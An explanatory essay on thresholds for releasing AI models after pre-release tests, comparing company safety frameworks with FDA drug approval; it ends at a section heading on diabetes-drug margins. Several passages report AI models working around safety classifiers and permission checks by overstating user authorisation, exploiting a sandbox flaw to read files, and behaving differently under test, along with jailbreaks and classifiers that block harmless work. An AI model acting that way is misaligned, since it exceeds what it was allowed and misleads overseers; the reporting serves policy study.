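# Setting thresholds for releasing an AI model from pre-release safety tests

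## Release decisions and the tests behind them

A release decision is an AI company's choice to release a finished model, release it with restrictions, delay it or withhold it. The company bases this choice mostly on tests it ran beforehand. The tests cover what the model can do, how well its safeguards hold up, and how it behaves while working with little supervision. A safeguard is anything that lowers the chance that a dangerous ability causes harm. Safeguards include training the model to refuse certain requests, classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), limits on who gets access, and account bans.

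Anthropic made two different release decisions in 2026. In April it published a system card (a lab's public account of its tests on a model) for Claude Mythos Preview but gave the model only to a small number of partners, for defensive security work, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. In September the company released one new model under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 went to the general public with extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, went to vetted people and organisations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September release runs past 200 pages and gives a fair picture of the evidence a lab has when it makes a release decision.

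### The evidence on the day

Much of the evidence concerns dangerous abilities. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the common ways of testing for them. In a relative assessment, testers compare the new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the company already judged safe enough. If the new model scores consistently lower, they infer that it is no more dangerous. In a bottleneck assessment, experts identify an obstacle that stops most would-be attackers, such as a lack of laboratory skill, and testers check whether the model gets a novice past it. In a threat simulation, novices work through a long stretch of a mock attack, some with the model and some without. The difference in their success rates measures the model's uplift, which is how much it raises a person's chance of causing a given harm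 compared with the tools they already have. Studies with human participants take longer than automated tests, which often give only a partial picture, but they provide better evidence about real risk.

All of these depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability. A model that refuses a question about viruses may still be able to answer it. Anthropic therefore ran several of its biological tests on a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, without the training against harmful answers. That version came from an earlier point in training, so the experts tested a model that was similar but not identical to the one on sale.

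Mythos 5.1 had mixed results on these tests. It scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above Anthropic's 0.80 threshold for notable ability. On virology questions with images it scored 0.58, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. But when testers had it design DNA fragments that would evade screening at gene synthesis companies, it met all five criteria for only one pathogen out of ten, well short of even the lower of two levels of concern. This reassuring result came from the weakest of the three tests. Anthropic has little faith in the test and plans to drop it, because its automatic grader can pass designs that would never yield a working virus and fail some that might. Anthropic concluded that the model may have crossed its threshold for helping people with basic training make known weapons, and applied the corresponding safeguards.

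In safeguard tests, the testers instead assume that the model has the ability and try to get at it through the defences. A red team (people or programs that try to defeat a model's safeguards before real attackers do) looks for jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing or staging a request so that the safeguards fail. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in Fable 5.1. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI retried the jailbreaks it had found in earlier rounds and ran new automated attacks.

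The model's own conduct also matters, even when every user means well. Anthropic ran automated audits of Mythos 5.1's behaviour and monitored Anthropic staff's use of the model. The monitoring caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These were fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and as far as Anthropic could tell, the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no aim of its own. An outside tester also saw it exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment it was running in, to read files elsewhere. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophe from misaligned behaviour as "low", up from "very low", and says this is because incidents in its cybersecurity tests left it less certain.

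Developers also rely on expert judgement where test scores are not enough, but experts disagree. Anthropic had specialists work with Mythos 5.1 on weapons scenarios and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading expert). Two of the chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. The biologists' median rating was 2. In a separate exercise, five biologists, each paired with a specialist in language models, used the model to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists, and seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. This suggests that the model makes up for much of the difference in expertise, although five teams are far too few to say how much.

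No formula turns this evidence into a release decision. When Anthropic judged that the catastrophic risks of Mythos Preview remained low, it acknowledged that the finding "involves judgment calls". The model had reached the top of the scale on many of the company's objectively scored tests, so staff relied on trends in performance and on colleagues' impressions, which Anthropic describes as subjective and not necessarily reliable. Anthropic also had to use judgment when the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 was tested for political manipulation and scored within the range the company associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. It classed the result as inconclusive because models had become too capable for the test and the targets were simulated people. Both reasons are sensible, but a threshold does little to constrain a release decision if the company can set a score aside after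 seeing it.

### Two ways to be wrong

A false pass means releasing a model that is too dangerous, and a false block means withholding or restricting one that is safe enough.

Someone who sniffs a carton of milk to decide whether to drink it can make two errors: throwing out good milk or drinking spoiled milk. Suppose that of 100 good cartons, 80 have no smell, 18 smell faintly sour and 2 smell strongly sour, while for 100 spoiled cartons the numbers are 5, 25 and 70. A cautious person who throws out anything with a sour smell wastes 20 good cartons and drinks 5 spoiled ones. A relaxed person who throws out only the strong-smelling cartons wastes 2 good ones and drinks 30 spoiled ones. Neither can reduce one error without increasing the other, because some good and spoiled cartons smell the same. To reduce both, they need more evidence, such as whether a little of the milk curdles in hot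 coffee.

Anthropic openly made this trade for individual requests to Fable 5.1. Because the model was better at hacking than its predecessors, the company gave its classifiers "a wider safety margin" and accepted that they would block some harmless work. It also reports that they block fewer harmless requests by mistake than Fable 5's did at launch. More accurate classifiers could achieve this without letting more harmful requests through, but a looser setting would let more through.

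False passes are also easier to notice than false blocks. A false pass can lead to visible harm, which people trace back to the company that released the model. After a false block, nobody sees what the model would have done, and the security engineer or biologist who would have used it has little evidence of what was lost. A lab that learns only from its visible mistakes will become more cautious after an incident, whether or not the evidence supports it, though commercial pressure pushes in the opposite direction.

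Chance also affects the results, since a model that fails a task once may succeed on the next try. Testers express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range around the measured result. If a model succeeds in 30 of 100 attempts, the interval runs from about 22% to 40%. If testers repeated the whole set of attempts many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the model's true success rate. More attempts narrow the interval, so with 300 successes in 1,000 attempts it runs from about 27% to 33%.

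The interval accounts only for chance, not for a badly chosen task or a model that performs below its ability in the test. Anthropic recently updated the software that runs its virology test that includes images. Claude Opus 5 led Claude Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 on the old version, but Mythos 5 leads by 0.59 to 0.55 on the new one. Chance, the new software, or both may explain the reversal. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful, but a rule based on which model ranked higher would have given opposite results on the two versions.

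### How a drug reaches the market

Drug regulators face both errors with every new medicine. In the United States, a company normally tests a drug in people in three phases before it asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell it. The FDA's *Step 3*, a guide for the public, gives typical figures for each phase. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to 20 to 100 people for several months to learn how much of it the body tolerates. About 70% of drugs go on to phase 2, in which researchers test the drug on up to several hundred patients for as long as two years, looking for side effects and signs of benefit. About a third of those drugs go on to phase 3, which involves 300 to 3,000 patients and lasts one to four years. Phase 3 supplies most of the safety data and usually includes the pivotal trials, the controlled trials the regulator mainly relies on. About 25% to 30%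 of drugs pass phase 3, so six or seven of every hundred that enter phase 1 get through all three phases. During a large trial, an independent data and safety monitoring board may watch the results and advise the company to continue, change or stop the trial. Often nobody else can see how patients on the drug compare with the rest while the trial is running. The FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft guidance, strongly recommends such a board wherever patients risk death or serious illness, though regulations seldom require one.

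The company then files an application with all its data, good and bad. According to the FDA's *Step 4*, reviewers have six to ten months, inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated or withheld data, and a senior official makes the decision. Because every drug can do harm, a "safe" drug is one whose benefits outweigh its risks. The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) calls this weighing "an informed judgment" about a particular drug for a particular use. The agency tolerates more risk in a drug for a grave illness with no other treatment than in one for healthy people. It also accepts some uncertainty at approval, such as how often rare serious harms occur. It can respond with warnings on the label, a risk-management programme or an order for further studies. After approval, the company and the agency carry out postmarketing surveillance, collecting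 and analysing reports of harm from general use. Sometimes there are also phase 4 trials with several thousand more patients.

### Policies that companies write for themselves

The closest thing AI has to an approval standard is a document that the developer writes. In 2023 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the frontier safety policy, in which a company states in advance which abilities would be too dangerous without stronger safeguards, how it will test for them, and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first version of its own policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve policies published by December 2025, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.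 According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the number had more than doubled within the year. Most large developers now have a policy, but at about that time METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, still showed six Seoul signatories without one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. California's Senate Bill 53 now obliges large developers to publish such a framework and comply with it, and a European code of practice calls on its signatories to set measurable tiers of risk.

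These policies are fairly loose. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stated safeguards or block release, and nine give conditions for halting a release. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the newest frameworks from five leading developers sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. Companies also rewrite their policies often, and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's. The most striking release restriction of 2026, the withholding of Mythos Preview, did not come from a threshold, and Anthropic states that its policy did not require it.

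### A product that people attack

Much of the drug regulator's routine may also suit AI models: fix the standard first, run trials large enough to meet it, let someone other than the maker decide, and keep monitoring after release. But a drug trial works because its patients resemble later patients and the drug does not change, so if 1 in 1,000 trial patients has a bad reaction, roughly 1 in 1,000 later patients will too.

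A model's safeguards face attackers who adapt their methods to how the defence reacts. A failure rate measured against last month's jailbreaks may mean little once somebody posts a new one online. Drug regulators face a milder form of this problem. When the FDA reviews controlled substances such as opioids, it weighs the risk of misuse, including by people who were never meant to have the drug. The problem is milder because one person's misuse of a pill does not make the next pill easier for everyone else to misuse. A model can also distort the test results by behaving differently when it recognises that it may be under test.

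So we need to work out how to turn test results into a release decision, and how much of a method built for drugs still works on a product that people attack.

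## Choosing what the threshold measures

With a capability threshold, a company limits what a released model can do. For example, it might hold back any model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen. With a risk threshold, the company limits the probability and size of harm, so it might refuse any release that adds more than one chance in a million per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. Drug regulators usually weigh each drug's harm against its benefit instead of fixing either kind of limit in advance.

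These approaches need different amounts of knowledge. Testers can check a model's abilities in a laboratory. To estimate risk, they must also know how many people want to attack, how many of them would get past the safeguards, and how well society would cope. Weighing benefit against risk also requires measuring the good the model does.

### Capability against risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) found that other dangerous industries often use risk thresholds. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Many industries use a pair of limits like this and require operators whose risk falls between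 them to keep reducing it until the cost of the next reduction would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

The main argument for doing the same with AI is that people care about harm, and ability is only a proxy for it. A model with an alarming ability may do little damage if attackers cannot get hold of it or if defences have improved. Koessler and colleagues noticed that companies setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether an ability could lead to catastrophe and paid less attention to how likely that was, which can make a threshold too strict. Risk also gives different dangers a common unit. A company can allow the same number of expected deaths from cyberattacks as from biological weapons, whereas capability thresholds chosen separately for each may allow far more risk from one than the other. A company that sets its risk limit before seeing the results will also find it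 harder to argue that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

Nobody can yet estimate these risks well. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the worst outcomes are rare. The relevant information is also split between AI companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might attack and how. A company that has committed to a limit in advance also has a reason to lower its risk estimate, since it cannot raise the limit, and the estimate involves so much judgement that this would be easy to do. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies ask separate assessors about each step of an attack, so that no single assessor controls the overall estimate.

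They discuss two further objections. The first is that people can use a general-purpose technology in countless ways and its maker cannot answer for all of them, so a regulator would have to say which harms count. The second is that someone must decide what a life is worth and how cautious to be under uncertainty. They reply to the second that companies already make such judgements implicitly every time they release a model.

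Koessler and colleagues propose using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. A company first decides how much risk it will accept. It then builds a risk model, which traces how a capability could lead to harm, and looks for the capability level at which the estimated risk would exceed that limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and testers use the usual capability tests to check whether an AI model has reached it.

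As an invented example, suppose the limit is an added 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a mass-casualty biological attack. Analysts expect five groups a year to try, and think a group that gets past the laboratory work has a 1 in 100 chance of completing the attack. The model may then raise each group's chance of getting past the laboratory work by at most 0.2 percentage points, because 5 × 0.002 × 0.01 = 0.0001. If fifty groups would try, the permitted increase falls to 0.02 points, so a wrong guess about the number of groups makes the capability threshold wrong too.

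For this reason Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform decisions without determining them. Crossing a risk threshold might oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests. They would even let a company keep a capability threshold that looks too lax given the company's own risk estimates, if the capability brings large benefits or the estimates seem unreliable. That exception leaves companies a lot of freedom, but outsiders could at least see the assumptions and dispute them.

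### What the companies' thresholds measure

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. It sets two capability thresholds in each of three areas. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it poses a meaningful risk of a new kind of route with no ready precedent.

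| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the full engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severities in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and executes new attack strategies from a high-level goal |
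| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by several months of progress at five times the 2024 speed |

If a model is rated High in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before outside release and security controls during development, chiefly to prevent theft of the model. For High cybersecurity ability, it also requires safeguards against harmful behavior by the model itself before large-scale internal use. For High self-improvement ability, it requires only the security controls. At Critical, OpenAI requires safeguards during development even if it doesn't plan to release the model, and it promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical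 standard.

OpenAI's framework defines the abilities fairly specifically, but it requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI mostly omits how much assurance the safeguards must provide, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". In effect, OpenAI has a detailed capability threshold and a risk threshold with no number.

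OpenAI first applied the Critical rule in 2026. It had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but in August its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the revision as work to come. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, described the two routes to harm that the safeguards had to cover, and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. A drug company, by contrast, would have to agree on its standard with the regulator well before it had the result.

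OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for complying with Californian and European law, includes among its systemic risks a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The dollar figure is at least a hundred times lower than the one in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI adds that it has sometimes treated a model as past a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had crossed it.

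Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains seven levels of two kinds. Critical levels mark a heightened risk of severe harm, and tracked levels, which Google DeepMind added in April 2026, mark significant risks that may appear earlier.

| Level | Kind | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift | Tracked | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant but not severe harm |
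| CBRN uplift 1 | Critical | Helps such attackers enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Cyber uplift 1 | Critical | Helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Harmful manipulation 1 (exploratory) | Critical | Can systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm on a severe scale |
| Stealth and situational awareness | Tracked | Understands its setting and evades basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind cannot rule out a serious loss of human control |
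| Machine-learning research acceleration 1 | Critical | Has already made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates |
| Machine-learning research automation 1 | Critical | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost |

The three critical levels for misuse mix capability with risk. A benchmark score cannot show "additional expected harm at severe scale" without an estimate of who would attack and how often, and Google DeepMind gives no figure for "severe". Once a model reaches a misuse level, the company releases it only after judging the remaining risk acceptable. At a critical level, the company also needs a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence for each step. It can continue developing the model without these deployment safeguards, but it does require adequate security for the model's weights, the learned numbers that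 make it work. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review by Frontier Risk, welcomes the tracked levels but finds that the company still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Anthropic once made a stronger promise, which its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels". Under the policy, if a model reached a stated ability, Anthropic had to have a stated set of safeguards in place.

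Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from 24 February 2026, replaced this arrangement. The policy, now at least at version 3.4, still has capability thresholds for help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. But for each threshold, Anthropic now lists both what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone.

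Anthropic's recommendations for all developers differ most from its own plans on automated research. It recommends that any developer at this threshold make a strong argument that no user, even one backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan is to pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work and publish its findings for outside review. It says that, acting alone, it cannot guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

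Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses to build safeguards while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the developer that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic has replaced the old promise with a Risk Report, published every three to six months. In each report, it estimates the risk that remains from each threat after safeguards and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments. For future models, it no longer specifies safeguards level by level and instead asks for a strong argument that the model is safe. Anthropic acknowledges a weakness in this approach: developers may disagree about what counts as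 a good argument.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions, and describes flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) gives a qualified defence in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, arguing that it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments that a company will not follow in practice. It adds that whether the change does good overall depends on how Anthropic implements it and how other companies react.

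Both points have merit. If a company drops a promise before the situation it was meant for arises, the promise gave outsiders less protection than they thought. But the old policy did not quantify "acceptable levels" either, so Anthropic always had some room to interpret the term. The larger loss is that a missing safeguard no longer automatically requires the company to stop. The company can now weigh it against other considerations, including the expected benefits and what its competitors are doing.

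### Standards that move with competitors

All three companies take competitors' models into account. OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind considers the abilities and safeguards of other public models, among other factors, because it reasons that a release adds little risk if a similar, less protected model is already available.

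If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly by its small share of that risk, it must publish how it compares with competitors and what it did to warn the public. If that argument plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve. Conversely, if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

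This logic is sound for a single release, because withholding one more model prevents little harm if an attacker can already get the same help elsewhere. It becomes dangerous when every company reasons this way. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies count the models they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. OpenAI's condition stops a company from being less careful than the competitor it cites, but every other company could still end up only slightly more careful than the least careful one.

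These competitor clauses also partly defeat the purpose of a fixed baseline. OpenAI measures biological uplift against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measures misuse against a world without generative AI, so a model does not look safer merely because other dangerous models have appeared. A competitor clause lets those other models affect the release decision anyway.

The FDA tolerates more risk where patients have no other treatment, so a risky new drug is harder to justify when a good one already exists, whereas a dangerous AI model is easier to justify when another already exists. This is partly because drug regulators consider the benefit a new product adds, while the competitor clauses are mostly about the risk it adds.

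### The benefit that no lab has to show

Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it must show that the drug works, normally in controlled trials. The regulator can then weigh the drug's benefits against its side effects. It may approve a cancer drug that kills a few patients if the trial shows that many more live longer.

No AI company has to pass an equivalent test. The companies' policies treat benefits as reasons to accept risk, but set no standard for proving them. Google DeepMind may accept weaker security for a model's weights if it judges that the benefits of releasing them openly outweigh the risks. Anthropic comes closest to the drug regulator's method. It must explain in each Risk Report whether the benefits justify the risks, but it does not have to measure the benefits in a trial.

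There is a reasonable case for this difference. A patient often cannot tell whether a pill helped, whereas a programmer soon finds out whether a model writes working code. A general-purpose model also has too many uses for any set of trials to cover. But customers' willingness to pay reflects only what the model is worth to them. It leaves out harm to other people and benefits that nobody pays for, such as basic scientific advances. Maritime regulators had the same measurement problem. Koessler and colleagues describe how the regulators used aviation companies' revenues as the measure of benefit when working out how much benefit should offset one death. That method would miss much of the good AI might do.

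Without evidence of a model's benefits, a company has a weak argument for accepting a substantial risk, though it can still defend a risk so small that almost any plausible benefit would outweigh it. If the risk is larger, the company is asking the public to accept a measured or estimated danger in return for a benefit it has only asserted. The relevant benefit is also smaller than it may look, because people without the new model can usually use an older one.

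### The break-even rule

A short calculation shows how benefit and harm together determine the acceptable chance of error. Let *p* be the probability, after all the testing, that the model is unsafe. A false pass costs *H*, a false block costs *B*, and a correct decision costs nothing. Releasing the model has an expected cost of *pH*. Withholding it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*B*, because the company loses the benefit only if the model was safe. Release is the better choice when

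*pH* < (1 − *p*)*B*

which rearranges to

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*).

If a false pass is 99 times as bad as a false block, then *H* = 99*B* and the limit is 1/100, or 1%. At *H* = 9*B* it is 10%, and at *H* = 999*B* it is 0.1%. If a competitor's model cuts both the added harm and the added benefit to a tenth, the limit stays the same, so a company that counts the fall in harm should also count the fall in benefit.

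*H* is the average harm from releasing an unsafe model, which may be far below the harm from the worst attack. Suppose an unsafe model adds a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an attack costing $500 billion. *H* is then $500 million per year. If the model would bring $1 billion of benefit per year, the limit on the probability that it is unsafe is 1/(1 + 0.5), or about 67%, so the company could release a model that was probably unsafe.

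Most industrial regulators would find that result intolerable if the attack also killed 1,000 people. In a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident on that scale ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. The break-even rule and a fixed risk threshold can therefore lead to opposite release decisions for the same model. A developer that wanted to copy a limit from another industry would still have to choose which one, since the strictest limit is 100,000 times lower than the loosest.

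A company can also release a model with restrictions, which gives it two limits instead of one. Suppose again that *H* = 99*B*, and that restrictions remove nine-tenths of the harm from an unsafe model and a fifth of the benefit from a safe one. Full release is best when *p* is below about 0.2%, restricted release is best between about 0.2% and 7.5%, and withholding is best above that. Good restrictions therefore make it reasonable to release a model when the company is much less certain that it is safe.

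#### When nobody knows the harm

The rule still works when *H* is uncertain, but the company has to use the average of the possible values, weighted by probability, rather than the most likely value. Suppose there is a 90% chance that *H* is 9*B* and a 10% chance that it is 9,999*B*. Using the likelier value gives a limit of 10%, while using the average, 1,008*B*, gives a limit of about 0.1%. Nearly all of the difference comes from the unlikely, very bad case, which is also the case analysts know least about.

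If *H* has no upper bound, the limit falls to zero and no release could pass. This is a practical difficulty, because Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk includes existential threats. If the benefits are unbounded too, the ratio has no definite value. A company could put a finite figure on the worst outcome, or drop the calculation for such harms and adopt a fixed risk threshold. Either choice is a value judgement. Even with a finite figure, the limit may be too low for any test to verify. At *H* = 999,999*B*, for example, it is one in a million. More testing is unlikely to be enough in that range, so the company would have to reduce the harm through safeguards or restricted access.

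#### When the costs fall on outsiders

The rule's limit also depends on whose benefits and harms go into it. Suppose that *H* is 99*B* for society, but the company receives half of the benefit and would bear only 5% of the harm, through lawsuits and lost business. The company's limit is then 0.5/(0.5 + 4.95), or about 9%, while society's is 1%. An honest company that considered only its own interests would accept about nine times the chance of error that is right for society.

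Even when the break-even rule counts everyone's losses, it may be unfair, because it accepts a loss to some people whenever others gain enough. A patient can refuse a risky drug and stands to gain from taking it, but the victims of an engineered disease may never have used the model or agreed to the risk. Regulators in other industries sometimes add limits that protect particular groups. American oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter risk thresholds near schools, hospitals and prisons. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators have the most legitimacy to define risk thresholds for AI, but they encourage companies to start experimenting with their own.

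## Setting the standard of proof

After choosing a threshold, a company must decide how sure it needs to be that a model is below it. Drug regulators set this standard of proof differently for benefit and harm.

### Two trials for a drug that does nothing

In a trial of a drug that has no effect, patients who take the drug may still do better by luck than those who take a placebo. Under the usual rule, the drug passes only if its group does so much better that luck alone would produce such a lead at most 2.5% of the time. Statisticians call this a one-sided error rate of 2.5% because it counts only luck in the drug's favour.

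Of 10,000 useless drugs, 250 would pass one such trial by chance. If those 250 went through a second trial, 2.5% of them, or about six, would pass again. The FDA long interpreted American law as requiring two trials. In 1997 Congress allowed it to accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence that the drug works.

The figure of six depends on the two trials going wrong independently. If patients in both can guess which pill they are taking, the second trial may repeat the first one's mistake. The FDA's draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) therefore says that two trials with different designs may be more persuasive than two identical ones. Similarly, an AI lab that runs the same benchmark twice reduces the error from chance but keeps any flaw in the benchmark.

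The share of approved drugs that are useless also differs from the 2.5%, because it depends on how many of the tested drugs work. Take 1,000 drugs and a trial that passes 90% of working drugs and 2.5% of useless ones. If 500 of the drugs work, the trial passes 450 working drugs and about 12 useless ones, so fewer than 3% of the passes are mistakes. If only 100 work, it passes 90 working drugs and about 22 useless ones, so 20% of the passes are mistakes. Requiring a second trial cuts that 20% to below 1%, but it also rejects nine more working drugs.

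### The FDA's move to one trial

In February 2026 Martin Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, then head of its biologics centre, announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the new default. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, accept the figures of 250 and six but argue that the difference matters less now because developers rarely test substances with no promise. Researchers often know how a drug acts in the body and can check for that effect in patients. Confirmatory evidence can come from that knowledge, from a related disease, from animal studies or from records of ordinary care.

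They also cite the expense of pivotal trials, which may cost $30 million to $150 million each and take years. They expect reviewers to examine a single trial more closely, and they note that even four trials can mislead if all are badly designed. The agency may still ask for a second trial if the drug's mechanism is vague, or if the first trial measured only a short-term or surrogate outcome or had some other weakness.

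Their main example is imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 based on blood counts. Deaths from the disease later fell enough to show up in national statistics. Imatinib is a good example of a drug that did not need a second trial, but they chose it knowing that it had worked, so it cannot show how many useless drugs a one-trial rule would let through.

Many of the critics objected to how the agency made the change. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) quotes Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner, asking what data supported the decision and whether Makary and Prasad had consulted anyone. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, found their reasoning about trial quality sensible but wanted far more detail, including on the promised monitoring of drugs after approval. Richard Pazdur, who briefly ran the FDA's drug centre,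 said the policy and the way it became public were among his reasons for leaving. Two agency sources told STAT (*FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*) that nobody had consulted scientific staff on the press release. Makary replied that the staff supported the initiative.

Other critics doubted that much would change. Califf said that more than half of approvals already relied on one trial with supporting evidence. Kaplan (2026) found in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* that from 2017 new drugs most commonly had one study behind them, and worried about the strength of the evidence. BioCentury's *FDA’s prosaic single-trial default standard* (2026) called the "surge" in drug development predicted by Makary and Prasad unlikely, and Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer newsletter, pointed out that the two had cited no evidence for it.

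The draft guidance that followed in June is more demanding than the article. The FDA now generally expects a company with one trial to have either strong confirmatory evidence or a "highly persuasive" trial. Strong confirmatory evidence would normally come from other controlled trials, such as those of the same drug in a closely related disease. A highly persuasive trial would measure something like death or irreversible illness, and its result would hold across different groups of patients. The agency warns that a 2.5% error rate may be too loose for a single trial if there was little reason beforehand to expect the drug to work. One trial with an error rate of 0.0625% would give the same protection against a chance result as two trials at 2.5% each. For grave diseases with no good treatment, the agency may accept a looser rate than 2.5%.

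In its notice announcing the draft, the FDA said it had removed an earlier passage about one trial being equivalent to two, because the law requires confirmatory evidence whenever a company relies on one trial. The agency took comments until 22 September 2026, according to Goodwin's *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026).

Prasad and Makary would accept fewer drug trials because biologists can often explain why a drug should work. AI developers can seldom explain from a model's internal workings why it should lack a dangerous ability, so they have a weaker case than drug companies for relying on a single test.

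### When the question is harm

A company cannot sell a drug until it shows that the drug works, and a small or careless trial will probably fail to show this. But if a regulator asks only whether the trial found a significant increase in harm, a small or careless trial helps the company, because it will probably find none.

Consider a trial with 1,000 patients on a drug and 1,000 on a placebo, in which ten people in each group have a heart attack. The risk ratio, which is the rate in the drug group divided by the rate in the other group, is exactly 1. For rare events, the 95% confidence interval runs from the ratio divided by *k* to the ratio multiplied by *k*, where

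*k* ≈ exp(1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b*))

and *a* and *b* are the numbers of heart attacks in the two groups. Here *k* is about 2.4, so the interval runs from 0.42 to 2.40. The trial found no difference at all, yet the drug might more than double the risk. With ten times as many patients and 100 heart attacks in each group, the interval narrows to between 0.76 and 1.32. (Even a trial with no heart attacks at all could not show that the risk was zero.)

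Regulators can reverse the burden of proof by setting a rule-out margin, a level of excess risk that the data must exclude before the drug may pass. The company must show that the upper end of the confidence interval is below the margin. A drug whose true risk ratio is exactly at the margin would pass only about 2.5% of the time, which is also the chance that a useless drug passes a single trial of benefit. Running a small trial now hurts the company's chances, because a wide interval will probably cross the margin.

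### The FDA's margins for diabetes drugs

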